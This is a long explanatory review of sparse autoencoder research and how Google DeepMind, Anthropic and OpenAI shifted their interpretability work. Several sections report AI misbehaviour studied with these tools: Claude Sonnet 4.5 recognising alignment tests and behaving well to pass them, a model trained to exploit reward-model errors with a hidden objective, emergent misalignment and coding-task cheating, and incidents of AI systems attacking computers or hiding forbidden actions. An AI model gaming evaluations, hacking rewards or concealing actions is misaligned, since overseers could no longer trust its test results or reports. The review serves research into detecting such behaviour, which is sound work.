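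None of this evidence rules out superposition in the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers), and they all write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 neurons per dimension, so their output vectors have to overlap even if every neuron has a single clear meaning.

Linsefors (2026) argues for this division in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among MLP neurons. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites results from a Goodfire method for breaking a model's weights into components, which showed fewer active components than neurons in the MLPs.

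On this view, the case for SAEs is weakest in MLP layers, and Arora and colleagues reasonably ask that new dictionary methods include neurons as a baseline there. The case is stronger in the residual stream, which has no neurons and is where researchers have most often used SAEs. Most of the residual-stream latents that Templeton and colleagues sampled had no close match among neurons in earlier layers. Some of those latents may be artefacts of the dictionary, but others could represent combinations of neurons that reading neurons one at a time would miss.

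## Which labs cut back, and what reasons did they give?

Of the three labs, only Google DeepMind has publicly announced a cut in SAE research and given poor results as the main reason. It did so in March 2025, before the 2026 studies of neurons. Anthropic kept building on dictionaries for longer, then added tools that don't need them. It has attributed its change of priorities mainly to the needs of current safety work. OpenAI has made no comparable statement.

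### Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team said it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", which meant doing less work on understanding and improving SAEs themselves. Smith and colleagues announced this in the same post as their probing experiment on harmful requests. The team kept SAEs as a tool for other projects and later released a second suite, Gemma Scope 2.

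The team had reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious safety problems, they should already make something new possible. One hope was that SAEs would find the true set of concepts inside a model. Smith and colleagues thought current SAEs were far from doing this, citing absorption and weak activations that fit no clear interpretation, and they were unsure that such a set exists. A more modest hope was that SAEs would provide an imperfect but useful understanding, for example one good enough to tell whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. An SAE with known defects could still do that, so the team judged SAEs by their performance on tasks.

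Smith and colleagues gave little weight to any single failure, including their own probing result, because nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs best. They were more concerned that people had found so few tasks on which SAEs clearly beat a baseline, and that most of these involved simple concepts such as regexes. They argued that if SAEs were a major advance, good examples should not be so hard to find. They had the same doubts about transcoders and about crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers or models.

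They also thought the field's large investment in SAEs made most sense if SAEs were going to transform the rest of interpretability. Once that seemed unlikely, they didn't think a moderately useful tool justified so much effort, and they speculated that researchers had over-invested.

#### What the team did not claim

Smith and colleagues said they did not consider SAEs useless and did not want everyone to stop working on them. They expected SAEs to help researchers explore mysterious failures in models, and had used them to find faults in their own training data. They also said it was very hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones, and that they might return to SAEs if someone made progress on the main flaws.

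They recommended that SAE researchers spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They thought it would be better to pick a known defect, work out its cause and check that a proposed change reduces it, as Matryoshka SAEs seemed to do for absorption. They also suggested making SAEs that need less compute, even if quality suffered somewhat, which is more attractive if nobody expects SAEs to find a model's true concepts.

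Smith and colleagues also criticised the common practice of measuring interpretability by averaging scores over a random sample of latents. This gives a latent that fires constantly the same weight as one that almost never fires. Suppose a dictionary has 9,900 readable latents that each fire on 0.2% of tokens and 100 unreadable ones that each fire on 20%. About 99% of the latents in a random sample would be readable. But a typical token activates about 20 latents of each kind, so about half of the latents active on that token would be unreadable. Smith and colleagues tried weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

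The team planned to move to three other subjects. The first was model diffing, which means finding what changed between two versions of a model. The second was models that researchers had trained to deceive, where they know what a good method should find. The third was models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

### The team's review of its own work

On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues described a broader change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now chose problems that mattered for the safety of advanced AI and measured its progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for goals the team cannot test yet, usually ones that concern future models. Engels was also a lead author of the study that tested SAE probes on 113 datasets.

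The review uses SAEs as its main example of how research can go wrong without such tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and Nanda and colleagues thought that "significant tactical errors" had greatly slowed its progress, which it had measured by reconstruction and sparsity. The team had taken up SAEs in the hope that they could provide a readable version of any activation, but it learned little about whether they could in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*.

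Nobody knew how to tell from reconstruction error how useful a sparse autoencoder would be. Zero error would have been excellent but was unrealistic. If a new design reduced the error from 20% to 15%, the recovered part might contain exactly what a safety monitor needs, or only details that no user cares about. The team's Gated and JumpReLU designs both reduced the error, but the team could not tell how useful the improvement was.

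Nanda and colleagues learned far more from testing SAEs on tasks. They had predicted that sparse SAE probes would generalise better than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning. They did better at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals of whether a model knows facts about a particular person or place. The team concluded that SAEs are a powerful tool for discovery, but that a researcher who already knows what to study should build a dataset for it.

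This account is persuasive, partly because the researchers are criticising their own decisions. But testing on tasks earlier might not have given the right answer. SHIFT, a practical test in 2024, looked like a clear success until somebody compared it with deleting gendered words. Nanda and colleagues accept that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception.

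#### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

In one example from the review, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and measured misaligned behaviour at 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic reduced this awareness by steering. They used one pair of contrasting prompts and took the difference between the model's activations on them:

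v = a(prompt that evokes being tested) − a(contrasting prompt)

They then subtracted this vector as the model ran, replacing each activation h at the chosen position with h − αv, where α sets the strength. Measured misalignment rose to about 8%. According to Nanda and colleagues, this was the best method available, and SAEs did not beat it despite years of work on finding cleaner directions.

The result shows that the original 0% was misleading, but the true rate may not be 8%. It could be higher, because the vector only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. It could also be lower if the steering itself caused some of the bad behaviour, which Nanda and colleagues call a core difficulty of such work. Researchers can check for this by subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size and seeing whether misbehaviour rises as much.

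The case fits the pattern of the earlier comparisons. Researchers knew which concept they wanted and could specify it with two prompts, so an SAE's ability to work without labels saved them almost no work. The case doesn't show that simple steering vectors work for most concepts, and in AxBench they did only slightly better than SAEs.

In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda was blunter than the written review and dismissed the field's pursuit of near-complete understanding as useless for this problem. Nanda also said the project had become possible only recently, because earlier models did not show this kind of awareness strongly enough to study.

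#### Reasons beyond the results

In the review, Nanda and colleagues also gave reasons for changing direction besides the disappointing results. They saw a substantial chance that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, would arrive within two to five years, so they valued work that would be useful in that time. They also thought newer models had made better research possible, because these models hack their rewards and recognise tests, and because researchers can now train a hidden goal into a model and check whether a method finds it. They thought the strongest argument for the new approach was that it already seemed to be working.

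Other reasons concerned the limits of existing methods. Dictionary learning still left a significant reconstruction error that showed no sign of going away. When a researcher switches off one component of a model, later components partly make up for it, so the component looks less important than it was. An agent produces its behaviour over many steps of sampled text and tool use, which makes it much harder to reverse-engineer than a single prediction. Nanda and colleagues could not rule out that ambitious reverse-engineering would succeed with more time, and described it as one bet among several.

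A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that this kind of reasoning steers people away from important science. The commenter argued that curiosity drives many major discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their work would change the world. The paper leaves room for curiosity but recommends setting a time limit and then looking for a task that can validate the findings. The team aims for two weeks in its own work but accepts that the best limit varies. Two weeks is very little time for the discoveries the commenter had in mind. The objection is weaker for SAEs, because the team had already spent much of a year on them and had made specific predictions that failed.

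### Anthropic changed its tools before its priorities

In January 2024, Olah, Carter and colleagues planned the Anthropic team's next few months, based partly on its new dictionary learning results. The first area on their list was superposition in attention blocks. Between March 2025 and July 2026, the team introduced three other methods for interpreting models. The first still used dictionaries, but the other two did not need them.

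#### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, describes an approach in which researchers first find features and then work out the circuits through which the features interact. SAEs were meant for the first step but made the second difficult. A latent before an MLP can affect a later latent through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so the connection has no short explanation.

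Anthropic therefore replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, the researchers also hold the attention patterns fixed. The effect of an active latent on a later one is then a simple product:

Contribution of s to t = (value of s) × (strength of the connection from s to t)

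This example uses invented numbers. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its "say Austin" latent activates only if that latent's inputs add up to more than 4. A "Texas" latent with a value of 4 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 2, and a "say a capital" latent contributes 3. Neither is enough alone, but together they contribute 5, so "say Austin" activates. An attribution graph maps these contributions from the words of the prompt to the answer, leaving out the weakest ones.

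With attribution graphs, Anthropic moved further into dictionary learning in the same month that Google DeepMind cut back. Researchers can use these graphs to answer a question that SAEs alone could not, but the graphs have some of the same problems. The transcoder does not fully reproduce the MLPs, so the graph needs error nodes that nobody can interpret. Each graph also covers only one prompt and, because the attention patterns are fixed, doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

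#### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which produces sentences instead of latents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that SAEs and attribution graphs had taught its researchers a great deal, but that trained people still had to interpret the tools' complex outputs. An NLA uses two modified copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, produces an estimate of the activation from the description alone. Researchers use reinforcement learning to train both copies together, with the aim of bringing the estimate as close as possible to the original activation.

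Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but it compresses the activation into text rather than a few numbered latents. An NLA has no dictionary, so nobody has to choose its size, and a description can combine ideas that an SAE would split among several latents. But researchers then have no fixed latents to count, switch off or look up again in another text.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nothing in the training directly rewards a description for being readable or true. They still found that descriptions became more informative during training in three Claude models. For example, the descriptions mentioned a user's occupation when the text implied it. Subhash Kantamneni, one of the lead authors, had earlier co-led the critical test of SAE probes.

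The most useful evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that caused dozens of odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Automated auditors then tried to find the motivation without seeing the training data behind it. They succeeded 12–15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. This is a large improvement, but auditors with NLAs still usually failed, and Anthropic describes the test as a toy model of misalignment.

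Anthropic also used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The descriptions contained such signs in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. They contained them in less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share for training. If NLAs tended to produce false signs of suspicion, these would probably have appeared in ordinary conversations too.

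NLAs sometimes make things up. For example, one description quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. People can catch that kind of mistake by reading the text, but they can't check claims about a model's reasoning that way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them with other methods. NLAs also take a lot of compute, because they write hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens per activation, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating 3 million tokens.

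In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trains a language model to write passages that strongly activate a given direction in another model. Anyone can check a passage by running it through the second model and measuring the activation. On Qwen3.6-27B, the method recovered new activations better than an NLA, and it found text that activated 89% of the SAE latents it had not been trained on. Someone still has to interpret the passages, whereas an NLA proposes an interpretation.

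#### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, is the J-lens that Shone and Dunlap used to read neurons' output vectors as words. It can read a whole activation in the same way. Its name comes from the Jacobian, a table of slopes, each of which gives the change in one number at the model's final layer for a small change in one number at an earlier layer. The average of these tables over many token positions is a matrix J. For an activation h, the lens then gives

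Word scores = U J h

where U is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final layer into scores for possible next tokens. Suppose that one unit of some direction raises the score for "Austin" by 0.6 in one text and 0.2 in another. The average slope is 0.4, so an activation with 5 units of that direction adds 2 points to "Austin".

The lens needs no dictionary and uses one matrix for every activation at a layer. But because that matrix is an average, it can hide real differences between texts, and some positions contribute very noisy slopes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026 describes an improved version, the J++ lens, by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey. They group the activations at each layer into clusters, calculate a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combine the Jacobians with learned weights. The weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. They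 also change how they calculate the slopes and filter out irrelevant words. In their tests, the new lens more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

Anthropic kept publishing on dictionaries after it adopted these methods. Its May 2026 update reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether the feature will steer behaviour. In June, it published a short note from its Fellows programme on SAEs that average over a whole turn of a conversation. In November, Shone and Dunlap argued for going back to neurons, but their post still listed SAEs and transcoders among the foundations of most interpretability tools.

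#### The priorities update of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey described a larger change at Anthropic. The interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how these work together. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to study models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

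Anthropic had wanted dictionaries for full decomposition, so the update gives them a less central place. It attributes the change to two new needs rather than to a failed test of SAEs. The first is that models' written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors need to look at the activations. The second is that Anthropic has real incidents to investigate, including some in which AI systems attacked people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Explaining these incidents often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time.

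### Would better results have changed the decisions?

Google DeepMind would probably not have cut back in March 2025 if SAEs had matched simpler methods. Its argument depended on SAEs' lack of success, and it had said beforehand that even coming close to a good baseline would be encouraging. By December, its reasons were more of a mix of evidence about SAEs and urgency about advanced AI. Someone who expects advanced AI to take decades could accept the review's points about reconstruction scores and still prefer more ambitious research.

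Anthropic might have made much the same change even if SAEs had done better. A project to decompose a whole model could succeed in five years and still not help a team that has to explain an incident this month, and labs are less willing to wait for a method to improve when the work is more urgent. But good SAEs would have been useful in that investigation, so the urgency of the work and the performance of SAEs are not fully independent reasons.

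Anthropic's update is therefore weaker evidence against SAEs than Google DeepMind's decision. Even that decision adds little to the experiments behind it, because Smith and colleagues based it largely on published studies. Counting both the studies and the decision would count the same evidence twice. The decision does add the judgement of people who had built many of the SAEs and had good reason to hope they would work.

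### OpenAI's change can only be inferred

OpenAI has not said publicly that it cut SAE research, so we can only judge from what it has published. In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and released code and SAEs for open models. OpenAI researchers were still using SAEs in 2025 to study how training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave more widely.

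In November 2025, Leo Gao and other OpenAI researchers took a different approach with weight-sparse transformers, language models trained from scratch with nearly all of their weights forced to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron reads from only a few dimensions of the residual stream, instead of all of them as in an ordinary model. Spreading a concept over many neurons would use up scarce connections, so training favors keeping each concept in one place.

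OpenAI limited the connections between neurons to train a model that is easy to interpret. Anthropic had earlier tried to train such a model by limiting how many neurons could fire at once, but gave up the idea before it turned to SAEs.

The researchers then removed every part of the model that it did not need for a simple task. One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit that remained, one neuron detected quotation marks and another distinguished single from double. An attention head then copied the type from the opening mark to the end of the string, where the model had to predict the closing mark. Across the tasks studied, such circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

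Making a model's weights sparser makes it less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gemma 2 2B, a small model by current standards, has about 2.6 billion weights. Some early experiments linked a sparse model to an ordinary one to explain the ordinary one, which would avoid replacing the models people already use. Nanda and colleagues saw some progress on models designed to be interpretable, but no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough for the most capable models.

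OpenAI's move to sparse weights could reflect doubts about SAEs or, equally, the interests of the researchers who remained after the Superalignment team's leaders left. OpenAI has since become interested in neurons as well. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that Altman, its chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

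## What are sparse autoencoders still used for?

People now use SAEs mainly to search for things they can't name in advance, such as what makes readers click on a headline or what changed inside a model during fine-tuning. The best evidence for this use comes from text analysis, where SAEs beat several simpler methods. SAEs have also given researchers useful leads in studies of language models, but few of these researchers checked whether a simpler method would have found the same leads. Google DeepMind and Alibaba's Qwen team have released large new suites of SAEs since the retreat began.

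### Finding concepts and acting on them

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. In the tests that SAEs lost, researchers chose a concept first, then tried to detect it, steer towards it or remove it. In discovery, researchers start with a question and look for concepts that might answer it. An "unknown" concept can be a familiar one whose relevance is unknown. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that surprising headlines get more clicks.

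SAEs do worse than probing and prompting on known concepts, partly because their reconstructions discard information that a probe can use, and partly because developers already train models to follow prompts. But probing and prompting require knowing which concept to look for. When a researcher doesn't know, an SAE can provide thousands of candidates, few enough to search but precise enough to be informative. The researcher can then check a candidate without the SAE. For example, if a latent leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can have a language model label the headlines for protests and test the claim directly.

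Some defects of SAEs are less serious when researchers check the hypotheses that SAEs suggest. A latent that misses half the headlines about protests would be a poor classifier, but it could still lead a researcher to the right hypothesis. However, checking can only remove wrong answers, so it can't supply a concept that the dictionary has missed.

The distinction between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones has exceptions. SAEs helped keep regexes out of generated code, although regex use is a known concept, and Peng and colleagues accept that better methods may make SAEs competitive on such tasks. Testing their position also requires comparing SAEs with simpler ways of discovering concepts, such as asking a language model to read the data and suggest hypotheses.

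### Hypotheses from labelled text

Rajiv Movva and others made that comparison on datasets in which each text has a label to explain, such as headlines with engagement figures or congressional speeches with the speaker's party. They trained the SAE on embeddings, which summarise each text as one vector, instead of on a language model's activations for each token.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the method in three steps. The SAE turns each embedding into a list of active latents. A statistical model then selects the few latents that best predict the label. One option is the lasso, a regression that chooses weights w to minimise

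Prediction error + λ‖w‖₁

The penalty sets most of the weights to zero, much as the standard SAE's penalty sets most latent activations to zero. Finally, a language model compares texts that strongly activate each selected latent with texts that don't activate it, and writes the difference as a hypothesis.

Movva's team compared the SAE method with selecting embedding coordinates directly, prompting a language model for hypotheses, topic modelling, and n-grams (short sequences of words). The SAE method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than these alternatives, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. This is the best-controlled positive result for discovery, but it is not independent support for the position paper's argument, because Movva is also a lead author of that paper.

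Searching thousands of latents can easily produce false discoveries. If a researcher tested 10,000 irrelevant latents at the usual 5% level, about 500 would look significant by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which applies SAEs to research in economics and social science, therefore uses formal tests designed for large numbers of hypotheses. It also uses an SAE trained on separate text, so the candidate concepts don't depend on the data used to test them.

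The search can also pick out latents that predict an outcome only because of some other variable. A latent for farming, for example, might predict a speaker's party only because rural states tend to elect one party. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* lets researchers control for such variables when they select latents. This requires little change to the method, because the selection step can use any statistical model.

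Movva and others also used SAEs on preference data, which records people's choices between pairs of answers and is used to train chat models. They found that people often preferred toxic answers and often rejected ones that emphasised environmental sustainability, which a developer would want to know before training on the data. Peng and colleagues mention no simpler baseline for this case. They also describe work that used SAEs to compare the outputs of two versions of a model. It found that OLMo2-13B was better than OLMo2-7B at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would".

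These projects use SAEs to analyze data, so the latents don't have to match anything a language model computes. Much of the criticism in earlier sections therefore doesn't apply to them, but they are also weak evidence that SAEs can explain a model.

### Searching inside a model

Anthropic's work on how a language model writes poetry is closer to the original purpose of SAEs. It used a type of transcoder, which Peng and colleagues count as an SAE for their argument. After the model wrote "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and before it began a second line ending in "rabbit", latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active. This suggests that the model had planned its rhyme before starting the line, and intervention experiments supported this explanation. A probe for "rabbit" could also have detected the plan, but someone would have had to think of training one.

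#### Anthropic's auditing exercise

In 2025, researchers led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic tested whether people could find a hidden objective in a language model. They trained the model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about the objective or its training, and three found the objective. The fourth team could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

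*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) cites the auditing exercise as a case in which some teams used SAEs to identify an unknown problem and trace it to the training data. The successful teams also used simpler methods, including searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The exercise is good evidence that SAEs can help with an audit, but it doesn't show that the teams needed them. With only four teams, it's also hard to separate the value of a method from the skill of the people using it.

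#### Persona latents and emergent misalignment

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to look for the cause of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly much more widely. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues found the same effect after training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.

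They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, using some of the model's own pre-training text. They then ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning and calculated, for each latent,

Change = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

They steered the model with each of the 1,000 latents that had the largest increases. They then chose the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned behaviour, limiting the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

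The most effective latent, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" latent, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to role-play jailbreaks. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the others responded to sarcasm or satire.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other bad behaviour. This is a good example of what discovery can add, because a researcher who started with the concept "insecure code" might not have thought to look for sarcasm.

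The toxic persona latent also gave an early warning of misalignment. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data were bad, the latent was noticeably more active, although the model still scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Misalignment appeared once the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent also became more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test too, but it was more deceptive on other tests.

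Working at about the same time, Soligo and colleagues found a similar direction more simply, by taking the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this vector to an aligned model made the model misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models made them more aligned. Wang and colleagues say, based on their experience rather than a controlled comparison, that SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler approaches did. The SAE's clearest contribution was to suggest what the directions meant, because each latent came with passages of text that activated it. Soligo and colleagues also found directions for particular kinds of misalignment, but they had to choose those kinds beforehand.

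OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that their audit was fairly easy. They already knew about the misbehaviour, had a reliable way to detect it, and were comparing models only a brief period of training apart. They also tried ranking the latents by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data, without using the misalignment prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still appeared in the top 100, so an auditor who didn't know about the problem might have noticed them. But confirming that the latents caused the misbehaviour still required a test for that misbehaviour.

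Later work found similar latents in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after fine-tuning. Latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, while those related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant became less active. Steering with a single latent produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and could bring misaligned models back almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents from an open pre-training collection for the latents' likely origins, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful power.

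*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites OpenAI's SAE latents alongside several results that did not depend on SAEs, including Soligo's, as evidence that different methods had found much the same thing. This agreement makes the persona explanation more credible, because the finding is less likely to be an artefact of one SAE. It also weakens the claim that researchers needed an SAE to find it.

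#### Does the model recognise a name?

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used Gemma Scope to study hallucinations, answers in which a model makes up facts. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and they discarded the cases in between.

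They gave each latent a score for detecting unknown entities:

Score = share of unknown entities on which it fires − share of known entities on which it fires

A latent that fires on 80% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones would score 0.7, the difference between the two rates. The researchers calculated this score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and picked the latent with the highest minimum score across the four, so that one type of entity couldn't account for the result. They reversed the subtraction to find a latent for known entities. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent fired on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the known-entity latent fired on "Michael Jordan".

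The latents also affected the model's behavior. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B sometimes declined to answer questions about unknown entities. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity latent, the model declined almost every time. Strengthening the known-entity latent made it decline slightly less often, and in one example the model invented facts about a basketball player who didn't exist. Editing the model's weights so that they could no longer write along the unknown-entity direction greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

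The researchers also found part of the mechanism. When the model recalls a fact, certain attention heads in the later layers copy information from the end of the entity's name. These heads attend less to the names of unknown entities, and strengthening the unknown-entity latent reduced their attention to the names of known entities too. This plausibly explains how one latent can stop the model from recalling a fact.

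The study is a less clear case of discovery than Google DeepMind's later review suggests. Ferrando and colleagues had sorted the entities into known and unknown before they looked for latents, so they could have trained a probe on the same labels or taken the difference between the two groups' average activations. Their main controls used random latents, which show that the chosen direction matters but not that an SAE was needed to find it. More surprisingly, a single latent worked for players, films, cities and songs. A probe trained on three of these types and tested on the fourth would show whether a simpler method could find the same general signal.

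They also looked for a latent that could predict errors on questions the model did try to answer. The best one, in the chat version of the older Gemma 2B, responded to text about undisclosed or uncertain information and predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. That is clearly better than guessing but too weak to warn of errors reliably, and a trained probe might have done better.

### Gemma Scope 2

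Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, nine months after announcing that it would do less fundamental SAE research. The new suite covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. Each layer has SAEs at three sites and a set of transcoders. Producing the suite involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, according to the release's blog post, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). Lieberum and colleagues reported storing about a fifth as much data for the first suite.

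*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) shows how the team responded to known defects, some of which had contributed to its decision to cut back work on sparse autoencoders.

| Problem | Change in the new suite |
|---|---|
| The first suite covered only three layers of its largest model | SAEs and transcoders at every layer of every model |
| The earlier chat SAEs had learned from ordinary text laid out as user prompts | Fine-tuning on replies that the chat models wrote to real users' prompts |
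| Specific latents absorb general ones | Matryoshka training |
| Some latents fire on a large share of tokens | An extra penalty on latents that fire often |
| Latents vary with the random seed | Several seeds for selected SAEs, so that researchers can measure the variation |
| A model may spread one feature over several layers | Crosscoders for four layers of each model, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest |

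The team also changed the transcoders. Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, and an ordinary transcoder has to use latents to imitate that part. The new ones can include a direct connection from the input x to the output:

Output = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x

The matrix W_skip handles the linear part, so the latents can represent the rest. Versions with W_skip were more accurate at the same sparsity, and Google DeepMind recommends them for tracing circuits.

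The penalty on frequent latents clearly worked, and its stronger form eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. The evidence that Matryoshka training reduces absorption is weaker. Google DeepMind's blog post says the training resolves certain flaws in the first suite, while the researchers' announcement says only that earlier work had found it helps reduce absorption. The main evaluations by McDougall and colleagues cover reconstruction, sparsity, firing rates and automatic descriptions, but not absorption or practical tasks. The researchers suggest that users of the suite compare SAEs with simple baselines on practical tasks, which they list as an open problem.

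#### Why release a larger suite after cutting back?

McDougall and colleagues say they were responding to a surge of work that used SAEs to study model behaviour and trace circuits, and that the quality of the research made possible by the first suite encouraged them. They were still interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in using SAEs to debug strange behaviour, but were "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures".

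These reasons are consistent with the team's decision in March to keep SAEs as a tool. Few outside groups could afford to train such a suite. The release used a great deal of computing power, but it took less new research and less of the team's attention than its scale suggests. The team reused most of its earlier training methods, and Callum McDougall led most of the work using code adapted from the first project.

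The suite is therefore evidence that Google DeepMind thought other people would find SAEs useful. It doesn't show that the team had changed its mind about the negative results, and the suite's technical paper reports no new comparison that would justify such a change.

### Qwen-Scope

*Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen team released for its models in spring 2026. There are 14 groups of SAEs, covering seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, two of them mixture-of-experts models. The SAEs use the TopK design with 50 or 100 active latents and cover the residual stream at every layer. The team presented them as tools for developing models as well as studying them, with applications in steering and evaluation and two projects each in training data and post-training.

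| Use | Result with SAEs | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Removed stray Chinese from an English answer and changed modern Chinese to a classical style | None, only individual examples |
| Finding redundant benchmarks | Rank correlation of about 0.85 with a measure based on models' scores | No other cheap measure |
| Classifying toxic text | F1 above 0.90 in English | No trained probe |
| Creating safety training data | 77.75% safety accuracy | 72.00% with untargeted synthetic data |
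| Reducing unwanted switches into Chinese | 0.22% of answers in Qwen3-1.7B | 0.81% with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.53% with the best alternative |
| Reducing endless repetition | Large reduction in three models | Small reduction with ordinary reinforcement learning |

#### Benchmarks and toxic text

A benchmark is redundant for ranking models if a small random sample of its questions ranks them almost as well as the full set. Measuring this directly requires testing many models. Deng and colleagues instead ran the questions through one model and recorded how quickly additional questions stopped activating new latents. They compared this measure with direct measurements from 26 versions of a model on 17 benchmarks.

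They also used latents to measure how much benchmarks overlap. Of the latents activated by GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 63% were also activated by the harder MATH benchmark, but 10% of MATH's latents were activated by GSM8K. They concluded that a test suite that includes MATH could drop GSM8K with little loss. That seems too strong, since 37% of GSM8K's latents did not appear in MATH. It would also help to know whether comparing the questions' words or embeddings would work equally well.

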